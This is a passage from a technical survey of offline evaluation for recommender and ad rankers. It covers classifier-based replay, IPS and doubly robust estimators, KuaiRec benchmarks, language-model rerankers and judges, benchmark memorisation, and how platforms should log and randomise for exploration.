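Some of a candidate's choices may have almost no counterpart in the log. Malmir and colleagues call a choice "cold-start" if the classifier's ideal probability for the old system is below a threshold $\tau$. The cold-start mass $\mu_j(\tau)$ is the share of candidate $j$'s choices that fall in this group. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the replayed requests and for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$,

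$$|\hat V_j-V_j|\le \mathcal{E}_j(\tau)+R_{\max}\,\mu_j(\tau)+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_j(\tau)$ is the reward model's average error on choices that the log covers well, with errors on all other choices counted as zero. The last term is the error from replaying only $m$ requests when there are $N$ candidates. It is about 0.012 for five candidates, 20,000 requests and $\delta=0.05$.

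More data reduces the last term, and also reduces the first if the reward model is flexible enough and the weights are accurate. It does not reduce the cold-start term, because the bound allows the reward model's error on those choices to be as large as the full range of rewards.

The loss from picking the wrong candidate is at most twice the largest error. Malmir and colleagues therefore suggest trusting the offline choice only if $2R_{\max}$ times the largest cold-start mass is no more than the loss the platform will accept, and running an A/B test otherwise. They intend this rule for very large logs, where the other terms are negligible.

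The rule is very cautious. In the simulations with the best overlap, the average cold-start mass was about 12%, so with $R_{\max}=1$ the guaranteed limit on the loss would be at least 0.24. The weighted reward model's actual average loss in those trials was zero to four decimal places. If a platform knows that every ad's click rate is at most 5%, it could set $R_{\max}=0.05$ and reduce the limit to 0.012, but that is still large compared with the usual differences between rankers.

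The threshold also has to depend on the number of candidates. Suppose ten candidates are identical to the old ranker. The ideal classifier then gives each of the 11 policies a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09, on every impression. With $\tau=0.1$, every choice would count as cold-start even though the log fully covers them.

### Simulated and production results

The simulator had 10,000 users and 1,000 ads. On each visit, a ranker chose the best-scoring of ten randomly drawn ads. Up to six candidate rankers had true values between 95% and 120% of the old ranker's. Each of the 350 trials used 70,000 impressions. In production, Malmir and colleagues compared five candidates that had each served a share of live traffic, so they knew each one's actual click rate. They repeated this comparison on 50 random subsamples.

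The table shows how often each method picked the best candidate. The last column is the average error in the estimated values in production, as a percentage of the true value.

| Method | Simulation, low overlap | Simulation, medium overlap | Simulation, high overlap | Production | Production value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS with classifier ratios | 60% | 65% | 71% | 24% | 4.1% |
| Direct method, unweighted | 67% | 87% | 96% | 36% | 14.1% |
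| Direct method, shared weighted model | 81% | 91% | 98% | 40% | 11.6% |
| Direct method, one weighted model per candidate | 75% | 83% | 90% | 24% | 12.4% |
| Doubly robust, unweighted model | 82% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Doubly robust, shared weighted model | 90% | 95% | 99% | 44% | 2.0% |

In simulation, the weighting helped most when the candidates differed most from the old ranker. With low overlap, it reduced the direct method's average value error from 7.2% to 2.7%, and the doubly robust correction reduced the error further, to 1.7%. With high overlap, there was little room for improvement.

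The simulation was favourable in two ways. The log recorded each impression's exact expected reward instead of whether the user clicked, which removed the largest source of noise in real data. The ten available ads were also random, so which of a user's possible ads the old ranker could show depended on chance. In a real system, the pool depends on targeting and past behaviour, which also affect clicks.

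The production results are much less decisive. The best method picked the best candidate in 44% of subsamples, compared with 20% expected from random choice. The difference between 40% and 44% is two subsamples out of 50, all drawn from the same traffic and the same five candidates. Wrong choices also reduced the click rate by almost exactly the same amount for the two doubly robust versions, about 0.0023 on average. The weighted direct method's top two candidates differed by 0.15% and swapped places in 24 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation could not separate them and that this set should go to an A/B test.

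IPS estimated the candidates' values far more accurately than any direct method but tied for the worst record in choosing between candidates, apparently because its errors varied from one candidate to another. It was wrong by about 2% for two candidates and 7% for the other three, which was enough to change their order. The weighted direct method was wrong by 11% to 12% for every candidate, so its errors largely cancelled in comparisons. The unweighted reward model was wrong by 14% even for the old ranker, whose impressions it was trained on, which means that much of its error was unrelated to new ads.

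### Can the classifier tell when it is failing?

Malmir and colleagues tested the classifier by removing ad features from its inputs. With no ad features, it could not distinguish the policies and gave every impression the same weight. The effective sample size rose from 59% to 100% of the log, which would normally suggest perfect overlap, but the actual overlap had not changed. IPS picked the best candidate 27% of the time instead of 62%, and the doubly robust method with the weighted model did so 84% of the time instead of 94%.

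Without the true policies, the evaluator cannot tell whether high overlap means the rankers are similar or the classifier lacks the features that distinguish them. Even with all the features, the rank correlation between the estimated and true ratios was only 0.47. The estimated cold-start mass was wrong by 16 percentage points on average, which is more than the 12% cold-start mass in the high-overlap trials. An A/B routing rule that depends on this estimate could easily misroute a set of candidates.

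### Two assumptions behind the replay

The method assumes the evaluator can replay each candidate on past requests. Meta did this in production by running the candidates on live requests without showing their choices to users, which guarantees they receive the right inputs. But the replay does not reproduce what happens after the ranker. Suppose the old and new rankers both choose ad C on 20% of visits, but on half of those visits C's advertiser has used up its budget and the system shows B instead. C then appears on 10% of visits in the log and 20% in the replay. The classifier estimates a ratio of 2 even though both rankers choose C equally often, and the direct method counts clicks on C that the new ranker would never get.

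The steps that make propensities unusable can therefore also distort the replay. A platform can test for this by replaying the old ranker and checking whether a classifier can distinguish the replayed choices from the ads that users actually saw. If it can, the later steps matter, and the evaluator should replay them too. Otherwise, the evaluator should at least compare each candidate with the replayed old ranker instead of with the log, though this helps only if the later steps affect both rankers equally.

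The other assumption is that the average reward of an impression does not depend on which policy produced it. This fails when the old system chose ads using information that is missing from the reward model's features. If the old system showed a loan ad only to people who had just applied for a mortgage, the logged click rate would be too high an estimate for other people with the same recorded features. The assumption also fails when a new ranker changes how often people see an ad. An ad that does well when shown once a week may do badly when shown five times a day, and a model that scores each impression separately will not capture this unless its features include recent exposure.

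The production test partly checks both assumptions, because each candidate's true click rate was measured on its own live traffic and so included the effects of the later steps and any change in users' responses. The doubly robust estimates were within about 2% of the true rates on average. That is reassuring for the five rankers tested, which had nearly equal click rates, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for a ranker that chose very different ads.

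### Using the method with a language-model reranker

Replay suits a prompted reranker well because it requires only the model's choices. The evaluator can run the model on logged requests and use the items it puts first, even if the model is hosted and returns no log probabilities. Malmir and colleagues assume that candidate policies are deterministic, but if a model's output varies between runs, the evaluator can average over several runs. The platform must have stored the full candidate pool, the text describing each item and the order of candidates in the prompt.

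The classifier also works without probabilities from either ranker, but its features must be chosen more carefully when one ranker is a language model. A language model may favour items with detailed descriptions or familiar brand names. If the classifier's features include only price and category, it will miss this difference and wrongly indicate good overlap. The reward model also needs features for description detail and brand. Without them, it will predict the same click rate for a well-described item and a poorly described one with the same price and category.

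A language model that ranks from text may also promote items that the old ranker rarely showed, which raises the cold-start mass. Changing the weights cannot help with these items because the log contains almost no responses to them.

Malmir and colleagues evaluate one ad at a time, but a reranker orders a list. To extend their method to a whole page, the evaluator could treat each item and its slot as a separate impression and add the slot to the features of both models. The result would be valid only if the reward in one slot does not depend on the other items on the page, which separate-slot weights also assume.

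## How often do the estimates pick the better ranker?

An estimator can be accurate about values and still choose badly, as IPS did in Meta's production test. Researchers therefore score selection separately, usually with three measures:

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of repeated trials in which the truly best candidate gets the highest estimate.
- Rank correlation compares the estimated order of all the candidates with the true order. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Both run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.
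- Regret is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the chosen one.

Suppose rankers A, B, C and D have true values of 0.15, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Estimated order | Finds the best? | Spearman | Kendall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | No | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| A, D, C, B | Yes | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D, C, B, A | No | −1 | −1 | 0.10 |

The first estimator picks a ranker that is almost as good as the best one. The second picks the best ranker but puts the other three in reverse order. Regret is the closest measure to what a platform cares about, but it compares the chosen ranker with the best candidate rather than the current ranker, so a choice with low regret can still be worse than making no change.

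### A table with almost no gaps

All three measures require the candidates' true values, which an ordinary log doesn't contain. Many researchers get them from KuaiRec, a dataset that Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) built from the video app Kuaishou. From two months of viewing in 2020, they selected 1,411 users and 3,327 videos so that the users had already watched as many of the videos as possible. Over the next 15 days, the app inserted the videos each user hadn't watched into that user's feed. The finished table covers 99.6% of the user–video pairs, and the rest are missing because some users had blocked certain video creators. Experiments usually use the watch ratio, the time a user spent on a video divided by the video's length, as the response.

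A researcher can use this table to simulate a log. A made-up logging policy picks videos for a user, and the researcher looks up how that user responded to them. The estimators receive only these records, but the researcher can use the full table to calculate what every candidate would have earned.

The simulation leaves out several things that matter on a real platform. Kuaishou shows one video at a time, so the table doesn't record how people respond to a page of several, and the reward for a page has to be calculated with a formula. Each user has a fixed response to each video, whatever they watched before it, so a policy can't wear users out or change their tastes. Simulated users also never leave the app. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the selection favours popular videos, and they removed advertisements, junk videos and spam beforehand. A ranker that promotes obscure or low-quality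 material would therefore face an easier test here than in production.

### Thirteen candidates and a thousand lists

Xie and colleagues tested selection on KuaiRec with 300 users, pools of 20 videos and pages of four. The logging policy was a SASRec model saved after only 200 training steps and sampled at a temperature of 3, which spreads its choices widely. It represents a platform that explores on purpose.

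The 13 candidates were six SASRec models from different stages of training, four copies of one of those models at other temperatures, two policies that sample from a separate model of the rewards, and a policy that picks at random. Each log had 1,000 lists, or about three per user, and there were 50 trials. Xie and colleagues calculated the true values by going through all 4,845 possible sets of four videos, using Forward-DP to compute each set's probability.

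| Estimator | Top-1 accuracy | Spearman correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, order weights | 6% | −0.53 | 0.209 |
| IPS, set weights | 8% | −0.45 | 0.204 |
| Self-normalised IPS, order weights | 26% | 0.24 | 0.059 |
| Self-normalised IPS, set weights | 22% | 0.27 | 0.058 |
| Doubly robust, order weights | 28% | 0.42 | 0.056 |
| Doubly robust, set weights | 18% | 0.35 | 0.072 |

Choosing at random would find the best of the 13 candidates 8% of the time. Plain IPS did no better, and it tended to rank the candidates in reverse order. The best estimator in the table found the winner in only 14 of 50 trials (28%). A score of 26% means 13 trials, just one fewer, so the results can't tell the better methods apart.

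The wrong choices mostly lost little value. The best candidate had a value of 4.42, so a regret of 0.056 is a loss of about 1.3%. Another estimator, which groups similar lists and self-normalises, did not choose the best candidate in any of the 50 trials, yet its regret was only 0.052. It kept choosing a copy of the winning model with a higher temperature, which had a value of 4.37.

### Why plain weighting reversed the order

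Xie and colleagues don't give a cause for the negative correlations, but heavy-tailed weights would produce them. Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly among the 4,845 sets, and one candidate always shows the same excellent set. Its weight is 4,845 on that set and zero on the others. If each log has 1,000 lists, the set is absent from 81% of logs, and IPS then estimates the candidate's value as zero. A candidate that also picks uniformly has a weight of 1 on every record, so its estimate is close to the truth. IPS would therefore rank it above the excellent candidate in those logs.

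The real candidates all sample, so the effect is less extreme, but the direction is the same. The estimate is usually too low for a policy that concentrates on a few lists and fairly accurate for one that spreads its choices. The best candidate in this experiment, with a temperature of 0.3, was concentrated. If the better candidates were generally more concentrated, the estimates would be too low mainly for them, which would reverse the estimated order.

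Self-normalisation removes much of the shortfall because it divides by the average weight, which is too low in the same logs. This change alone turns both negative correlations in the table positive. The doubly robust estimators can use their reward model for lists missing from the log.

The results for longer pages fit this explanation. With six videos per page, the candidates' values all lay between 3.28 and 3.64, and the logging policy, which was broad, was near the top at 3.62. One estimator in the study multiplies together a separate weight for each video on the page without self-normalising, and Xie and colleagues describe estimators of this kind as biased towards broad policies. With six videos, this estimator picked the best candidate in every trial, with a correlation of 0.91 and zero regret. With four videos, its correlation was −0.53 and its regret was 0.369, the highest in the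 study. An estimator that favours broad policies will appear accurate when a broad policy is best, so its results on one benchmark are a poor guide to how well it will do on another.

The six-video case also shows why the comparison should include the current ranker, which is the logging policy. Switching away from it could gain at most 0.02 and lose as much as 0.34.

Set weights had a clearer advantage on the longest pages, which held eight videos. On those pages, plain IPS found the best candidate 44% of the time with set weights and 24% with order weights.

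### SASRec against a language model

Xie and colleagues also added three versions of a reranker based on Qwen2.5-3B, at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The prompts described each video by its category. This comparison used only 30 users, because the computation needed to run the language model grows with the number of users.

| Videos per page | Pool size | Value of the Qwen rerankers | Value of the best SASRec |
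|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 4.02 to 4.13 | 4.62 |
| 6 | 20 | 3.64 to 3.69 | 3.61 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 1.04 |

SASRec wins with four and eight videos, and the language model wins with six. Xie and colleagues calculated the exact values by looking up the reward of every possible set in the full table, without using an estimator or logged samples. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a platform could have identified the winner from its log.

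Picking the better ranker would have been hard with six-video pages. The best Qwen reranker leads by 0.08. In the study's separate test of value estimates, with 500 records and six-video pages, the typical error was 2.19 for IPS with set weights and 1.08 for the doubly robust version. The lead is less than a tenth of the smaller error, although that test used a different logging policy and a smaller pool, and some of the error would cancel when comparing two rankers on one log.

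The changes of winner may also come more from the reward formula than from users, none of whom ever responded to a whole page. The formula adds up discounted watch ratios and includes a term for each pair of videos on the page, to represent diminishing returns. A page of four has 6 pairs, a page of six has 15 and a page of eight has 28, so these terms matter more as pages get longer. The last row changes the pool as well as the page length, which makes it harder to say what brought SASRec back to the top.

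### A language model as judge

An evaluator can ask a language model which of two lists a user would prefer, rather than reweighting a log. Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025, revised 2026) compared this approach with IPS and the pseudoinverse estimator in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*. They trained six recommenders, including SASRec, on news clicks and on Spotify playlists, and had each produce a ten-item list for each of 100 users. They gave the language model a user's history and the titles in two lists. It voted several times on each pair, with each list first in half of the votes to cancel any preference for the first position. They then used a statistical model to rank the recommenders from the wins, losses and ties.

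The reference ranking came from a score that combines four offline metrics: NDCG against held-out interactions, diversity (how much the items differ), novelty (how rare they are) and serendipity (whether the user interacted with items other than those most expected for them). Bonin and colleagues tried three sets of weights. The accuracy version gave NDCG 70% of the weight, the diversity version gave NDCG 10% and diversity 40%, and the third version weighted all four metrics equally.

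| Kendall's tau with the reference ranking | IPS | Pseudoinverse | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy version | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Diversity version | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The judge also had a tau of 0.40 with equal weights. Bonin and colleagues conclude that its ranking is more stable, while the off-policy estimators are reliable only when the target reward matches the logged behaviour. They report that none of these correlations is statistically significant. This is unsurprising with only six recommenders, although a perfect 1.00 without ties would normally be significant. They then trained five variants of each recommender. With these 30 candidates, the off-policy estimators' negative correlations under the diversity version became significant, with p-values of 0.010 for news and 0.020 for music. Variants of the same recommender are not independent, so those p-values probably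 overstate the evidence.

The comparison is also weaker evidence against off-policy evaluation than it appears. The IPS method here weights an NDCG score, so it estimates a form of accuracy, and there is no reason to expect its ranking to match one based mainly on variety. An evaluator can calculate diversity and novelty directly from the new ranker's lists and the catalogue data, without estimating how users would respond. These two metrics make up 65% of the diversity version. The propensities were also fitted estimates, and for the Spotify data there were no ranker's probabilities to estimate, because people made the playlists themselves.

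Stability is a weak recommendation for the judge if its ranking is unrelated to accuracy. Part of its agreement with the diversity version may come from its instructions, which list diversity as one of the four criteria to weigh. Other results raise doubts about individual verdicts:

- The highest agreement between any judge and the reference score was 66% of comparisons. The model that achieved it almost always declared a winner when both lists were identical.
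- Judges were right less often when the two lists' scores were further apart, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.69. Bonin and colleagues treat this as a sign of a reliable judge, but a useful judge should find large differences easier to spot.

The main limitation is that the judge only shows which list a language model rates as more suitable. That rating may depend on familiar titles or a consistent theme, while a click also depends on the user's mood, the picture and what else is on the screen. The reference score doesn't include live responses either. Bonin and colleagues say the judge still needs to be run alongside a real A/B test, and they propose it only for screening candidates before such tests.

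### Simulated users

A more elaborate version has the language model act as the user. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a mock film site with posters, detail pages and ratings. Their simulated users have preferences drawn from real viewing histories, a memory of past sessions and a fatigue score that eventually makes them leave. The simulated click rates put five recommenders in a sensible order, with random choice last and a neural network called DeepFM first.

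However, the results column labelled "Real-World" contains Recall@20 and NDCG@20 on held-out interactions. The agreement therefore shows that simulated clicks track held-out accuracy, which can itself rank policies wrongly. The simulated click rates also depended heavily on the language model. For DeepFM's film recommendations, the rate was 45% with GPT-4o, 29% with GPT-4o-mini and 54% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A platform would need to calibrate these rates on real users before using them to forecast clicks.

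### Sparse tests against dense ones

The reliability of held-out accuracy matters if it is the reference for judges and simulated users. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) checked it against fuller data in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, where convergent validity means that two measurements of the same thing agree. They trained dozens of recommenders on ordinary, sparse records, then ranked them both by held-out interactions from those records and by a much denser set of responses. Neither ranking involved a live test or an off-policy estimator.

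For films, the dense data came from 51 MovieLens users who rated how much they wanted to watch films suggested by several recommenders. The main dense test scored lists of ten films and counted a film as relevant if the user was very interested in it. Kendall's tau between the sparse and dense tests' rankings was between 0.17 and 0.29, depending on the sparse test's method of choosing candidates, list length and definition of a relevant film. It reached at most 0.43 when the dense test used lists of 100.

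For KuaiRec, all 162 combinations of sparse and dense tests gave negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.59. The best model on the dense data, a matrix-factorisation model (BiasedSVD), had an NDCG of 0.67 there and almost zero on the sparse test. One likely reason is that a model trained to predict watch ratios can give top ranks to videos that the platform never showed the user. The sparse test counts these videos as misses, while the dense test includes the user's responses to them.

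Parajuli and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. They mention that some models had to treat watch ratios as ratings, and that they couldn't split KuaiRec's records by time. Que and colleagues had found weak positive correlations on the same dataset with other recommenders and another test design, so even the sign of the relationship seems to depend on such choices.

More random data doesn't necessarily make the ranking stable either. When Gao and colleagues drew smaller test sets from the full KuaiRec table, the ranking of conversational recommenders changed with the amount of data, even when they sampled the responses uniformly at random. Filling in the missing responses with predicted ones solved the problem only in some cases.

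### Estimates against live tests

Comparisons with live experiments are the most relevant evidence but the hardest to obtain, because a platform has to run the tests it hopes to avoid. Gilotte and colleagues published *Offline A/B Testing for Recommender Systems* in 2018, and Gruson and colleagues studied a more specific choice in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*. Recent work such as *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) still cites both. *Identifying Offline Metrics* (2025) studies how offline metrics relate to the online metrics a business cares about.

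The strongest recent agreement comes from Netflix, for a narrower question than choosing a ranker. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, estimate how much engagement a row of titles adds to the home page, allowing for whatever the recommender would put in its place. They split the answer into two factors:

$$\text{contribution of a row}=\text{gain when the row is eligible}\times\text{share of cases in which it is eligible}$$

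For example, if a row adds 0.05 hours of viewing when it is eligible, and it is eligible on 20% of visits, it contributes 0.01 hours per visit. Netflix estimates the hours a row adds when eligible with self-normalised weights, using selection probabilities that an exploration system records. It clips these probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and requires at least 100 observations of each row.

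In 11 A/B tests, Netflix removed series of rows from the recommender and measured the loss of engagement. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in measured losses between tests ($R^2 = 0.82$). This is good evidence that recorded propensities can support useful estimates on a real platform.

The same agreement may not hold when comparing rankers. Removing one row leaves the rest of the system in place, and the exploration system produces pages both with and without that row. A new ranker can change every slot at once, which requires much larger weights. Some of the 82% may also reflect the size of the removals, since any sensible estimator should show a larger loss of engagement when more popular rows are removed. Guo and colleagues tried several estimators before choosing this one. If they compared them on the same 11 tests, the reported agreement would be somewhat inflated.

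Meta's production test is closer to the choice a platform faces, and in that test even the best method failed to pick the winner more than half the time. This is compatible with Netflix's result because Netflix's tests varied enough in size for the estimates to distinguish them, while Meta's leading candidates were nearly equal.

### When the model has already seen the answers

Public datasets have a further problem when the ranker, judge or simulated user is a language model, because the model may have read them during training. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) quotes earlier work that found memorisation rates of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for the largest LLaMA-3.1 model on MovieLens-1M, a collection of about a million film ratings. *GLoSS* (2025) gives 5.82% for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 model. According to *Exploring Approaches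 for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026), the earlier work also found that models that had memorised more of the data made better recommendations on it.

A memorisation rate can include both film titles and users' ratings that a model can recite from the dataset. Memorising titles is harmless and perhaps useful, but the ratings are the answers the model is tested on.

Suppose a language-model reranker can predict a user's next film 30% of the time without memorization, and SASRec can do so 35% of the time. If the language model has also memorized 20% of the hidden interactions, its measured recall rises to $0.20+0.80\times0.30=0.44$, well above SASRec's 0.35, even though it would perform worse than SASRec on new users.

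The same leak can distort off-policy tests even when the estimator is accurate. In a simulation built from a table the reranker has memorised, the reranker chooses items with high recorded rewards, so its true value within the simulation is high and an accurate estimator will give a high estimate. That doesn't show that the reranker would do as well on a live platform. If a language model that has memorised the responses serves as the reward model, the direct method will also look more accurate than it would with unseen responses. Zhang and colleagues' simulated film viewers run on an extended version of MovieLens-1M, so their language models may have memorised data about some of the users they imitate.

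Recommenders can also memorise the data they are directly trained on. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues in which much of the advantage of recommenders built from language models came from cases where the correct item had directly followed another item in the training data. Such a model may do well on a test full of familiar sequences and worse on a catalogue that changes every day.

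*GLoSS* describes its risk of memorisation as low because it uses small models and Amazon data, but a low memorisation rate on MovieLens is only indirect evidence about Amazon data. The prompts in Xie and colleagues' comparison described videos only by category, so Qwen had little to recognise. The simplest protection for a platform is to test on private records created after the model's training data ends.

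## What should a platform record, and when is a live test needed?

Private records help only if the platform saved enough about each decision when it was made. Most platforms keep impressions and clicks, but other details of the decision are hard to reconstruct later because candidate pools change from hour to hour and providers retire old models.

| What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Request ID, time, and the user's history as the ranker received it | Matching later rewards to the decision, and running a new ranker on the same inputs |
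| Candidate pool, item descriptions, and the order of items in the prompt | Replaying a language model, and telling items the ranker passed over from items it never received |
| Every candidate's score, and the rule that turned scores into a page | Calculating the probability of any item, slot or list, and checking support in each context |
| Propensity of the logged choice | IPS and doubly robust estimates |
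| Version of the ranker, prompt and sampling settings | Separating the policies in a mixed log, and rerunning an old one |
| The ranker's choice, and the final page in displayed order | Measuring how often later filters change the page, and weighting each slot |
| Responses in each slot, and what followed each click | Position-based and click-based weights |

Scores take up little space. If each item's identifier and score take up 12 bytes together, a pool of 200 items needs 2.4 kilobytes per request, and a million requests need 2.4 gigabytes.

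The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes how to collect these records. When a server makes a choice, it immediately logs the context, the choice, the choice's probability and a unique ID. The reward usually arrives later through another system, and the platform uses the ID to match it to the logged choice.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) lists errors that developers had encountered in practice and could avoid by logging at the moment of decision. For example, another process may update a user's browsing history between the decision and the analysis, so the evaluator uses inputs the ranker never had. A business rule may also replace the ranker's choice, so the log pairs the replacement with the original item's probability.

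The second error can be large. In the three-item example, suppose a filter replaces C with A half the time. A log of 10,000 visits then contains 500 showings of A with C's propensity of 0.1. IPS would estimate a click rate of 0.15 for "always choose A", when the true rate is 0.10. Recording the ranker's original choice corrects this. The estimate then treats the filter as part of what happens after a choice, which is valid if the filter would treat the new ranker's choices the same way.

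*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends keeping these records separate from ordinary diagnostic logs, because a developer may later change a field in a diagnostic log without knowing that an evaluation depends on it.

### Randomising outside the language model

Tanaka and colleagues found that estimators that rely on the logging policy's randomness are severely biased when that policy is deterministic. A hosted language model may vary its answers, but the platform often can't learn the probability of each answer. The platform can avoid this problem by letting the model rank the items and then randomizing the ranking itself with known probabilities.

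If the model gives each candidate a score, the platform can use Plackett–Luce sampling without drawing the items one by one. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) does this by adding random "Gumbel" noise to each score and sorting from highest to lowest. Each noise value is $-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose items A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.9 and −0.3. The noisy scores are 2.2, 2.9 and −0.3, so the page shows B, A, C. The probability of this order still depends only on the original scores, so it is 0.216, the same as when the platform draws the items one by one.

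A model that outputs only an ordering provides no scores, but the platform can assign them by rank, such as 0 for the first item, −3 for the second and −6 for the third. The model's first choice then stays on top about 95% of the time, but the probabilities fall so quickly that the 20th item would reach the top less than once in $10^{24}$ visits. To get useful records of low-ranked items, the platform can instead show the model's choice on 95% of visits and a uniformly random item from the pool on the other 5%.

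Swapping items disturbs the page less. Suppose a page has six items, and on 20% of visits the platform swaps one of the five neighbouring pairs, chosen at random. Each swapped order has a propensity of 0.04, so the log can evaluate a ranker that makes any one of these swaps, with weights of at most 25. The same records help to estimate examination probabilities. Athey and colleagues recount that Bing randomised the positions of its top advertisements to measure the effect of position. Swaps within the page provide no evidence about items that weren't on it.

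With all these methods, the platform logs the model's output as part of the context and records the probability of showing the page given that output. This propensity is exact even if the provider hides log probabilities or changes the model without notice.

### How many visits does exploration need?

Take a page with one slot, a pool of 20 items and 5% uniform exploration. The current ranker's choice has a propensity of 0.9525, and every other item has a propensity of 0.0025. Suppose a new ranker is deterministic and its choices have a click rate of 0.1. For click rewards, the number of records that IPS needs for a standard error of $s$ is

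$$n=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2r]-V(\pi)^2}{s^2}$$

If the new ranker's choice always differs from the current one's, the weight is 400 on one record in 400 and zero on the rest. The first term is then $0.0025\times400^2\times0.1=40$, and a standard error of 0.001 requires about 40 million records.

| How the platform measures the new ranker | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| From the log, if the rankers disagree on every visit | 40 million |
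| From the log, if they disagree on 10% of visits | 4.1 million |
| By running it live | 90,000 |

Better estimators don't help much here. Self-normalisation reduces the 40 million needed to 36 million. Increasing exploration to 20% reduces the requirement to 10 million, but even a completely random log would need 2 million.

Exploration also reduces clicks. If a random item has an average click rate of 0.04 and the current ranker's choice has 0.10, then 5% exploration loses 0.003 clicks per visit. This is 3% of all clicks, or 120,000 clicks over 40 million visits. A live arm of 90,000 visits would lose only 5,400 clicks even if the new ranker were as bad as random choice.

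A platform with one new ranker to evaluate would therefore do better to run it live. The exploration log becomes worthwhile when it is reused many times, since the same records can evaluate any number of rankers, including ones not yet built. If the new rankers' different choices were as bad as random ones, it would take 23 rankers to justify the log. This number is the same whether they disagree with the current ranker on every visit or on 10% of visits, because less disagreement reduces both the visits the log needs and the clicks each live arm loses.

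### Where to explore

Uniform exploration spends most of its visits on items that no sensible ranker would show. Douglas and colleagues work out which logging policy gives IPS the lowest error, depending on what the platform knows in advance:

- If it knows neither the target policy nor the click rates, uniform sampling has the smallest worst-case error.
- If it knows the target policy but not the click rates, the best choice by the same standard is to run the target policy itself.
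- If it knows both, the best logging policy is proportional to $\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{r(x,a)}$.

In the three-item example, the last rule would show A, B and C with probabilities 0.06, 0.27 and 0.66. With 10,000 records, IPS would have a standard error of 0.00427, compared with 0.00433 for a live run and 0.0104 using the old ranker's log. Users would also click more during logging, at a rate of 0.26 instead of 0.25. The small improvement over a live run disappears when the target is deterministic, because the rule then shows the target's choice.

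The rule also requires the click rates, which the platform can only predict. Douglas and colleagues suggest moving each prediction $\hat r$ towards the average prediction for that context, $\bar r$:

$$\tilde r=(1-c)\,\hat r+c\,\bar r,\qquad c=1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat r,r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}$$

The covariance comes from past records that the prediction model did not train on. If $c$ is 0.5 and the average is 0.10, a predicted click rate of 0.30 becomes 0.20. In the paper's simulations, poor predictions could make estimates from the designed log less accurate than those from a live run, and this adjustment reduced that loss of accuracy.

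A platform that expects to evaluate several rankers can replace $\pi(a\mid x)$ in the rule with its root mean square across those rankers. Suppose two candidates always show different items with equal click rates. The rule gives each item half the visits, and IPS then needs 190,000 visits to estimate both click rates with a standard error of 0.001. Two separate live arms would need 180,000 in total. Sharing a log saves visits only when the candidates sometimes show the same item, because those visits count for both.

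Simple logging policies can come close to the best design. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items and a target policy that chose evenly among its top 200. The best softmax logging policy had nearly 50 times the mean squared error of the best logging policy that chose evenly among its own top $k$ items. But a log from that top-$k$ policy has no support outside the top $k$, so it would be useless for evaluating a later ranker that promoted other items. When the target is unknown, Douglas and colleagues recommend spreading choices more widely.

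### The item that nearly appeared

Athey and colleagues' proposal, to log one item $b$ that the system could have shown instead of item $a$, along with their relative probability, takes little computation if the system samples from scores:

$$\frac{\pi_0(b\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=e^{(\ell(b)-\ell(a))/T}$$

The sum over the whole catalogue cancels, so the platform needs only two scores. Many multi-stage recommenders already log some of the items they didn't show.

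Athey and colleagues prove that such records identify the average effect of showing content with a particular feature. For example, a property site could estimate whether listings with professional photographs get more enquiries. If those listings also tend to have newer kitchens, the estimate includes the kitchens' effect. The site can use it to decide whether the ranker should promote such listings more often, but not to tell an owner how many more enquiries better photographs would bring.

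### Two public logs with random items

Open Bandit, the ZOZOTOWN dataset, records the probability of showing each item in each of three slots. Saito and colleagues calculated these probabilities by simulating the policies with the parameters used during the experiment. They also released the code so other researchers can rerun the policies.

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on Kuaishou, the video app that also supplied KuaiRec. For about two weeks, each time the app recommended a list, there was a fixed probability that it would replace a randomly chosen video in the list with one drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583. The authors withheld that probability for commercial reasons.

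| | Open Bandit | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the random draw | 80 | 7,583 |
| Random records | 2.7 million | 1.2 million |
| Probability of each item in each slot | Yes | No |
| User IDs and long histories | No | Yes |

KuaiRand is still useful without the intervention probability. When the app intervenes, each video in the pool has a 1/7,583 probability of being inserted, so an evaluator can estimate the value of a policy for choosing the inserted video. But a deterministic policy would match only about 156 of the 1.2 million records. Combining the insertions with the ordinary recommendations would require the intervention probability. Neither dataset is enough to evaluate a sequential reranker of whole pages, because Open Bandit lacks the histories and KuaiRand lacks the list probabilities.

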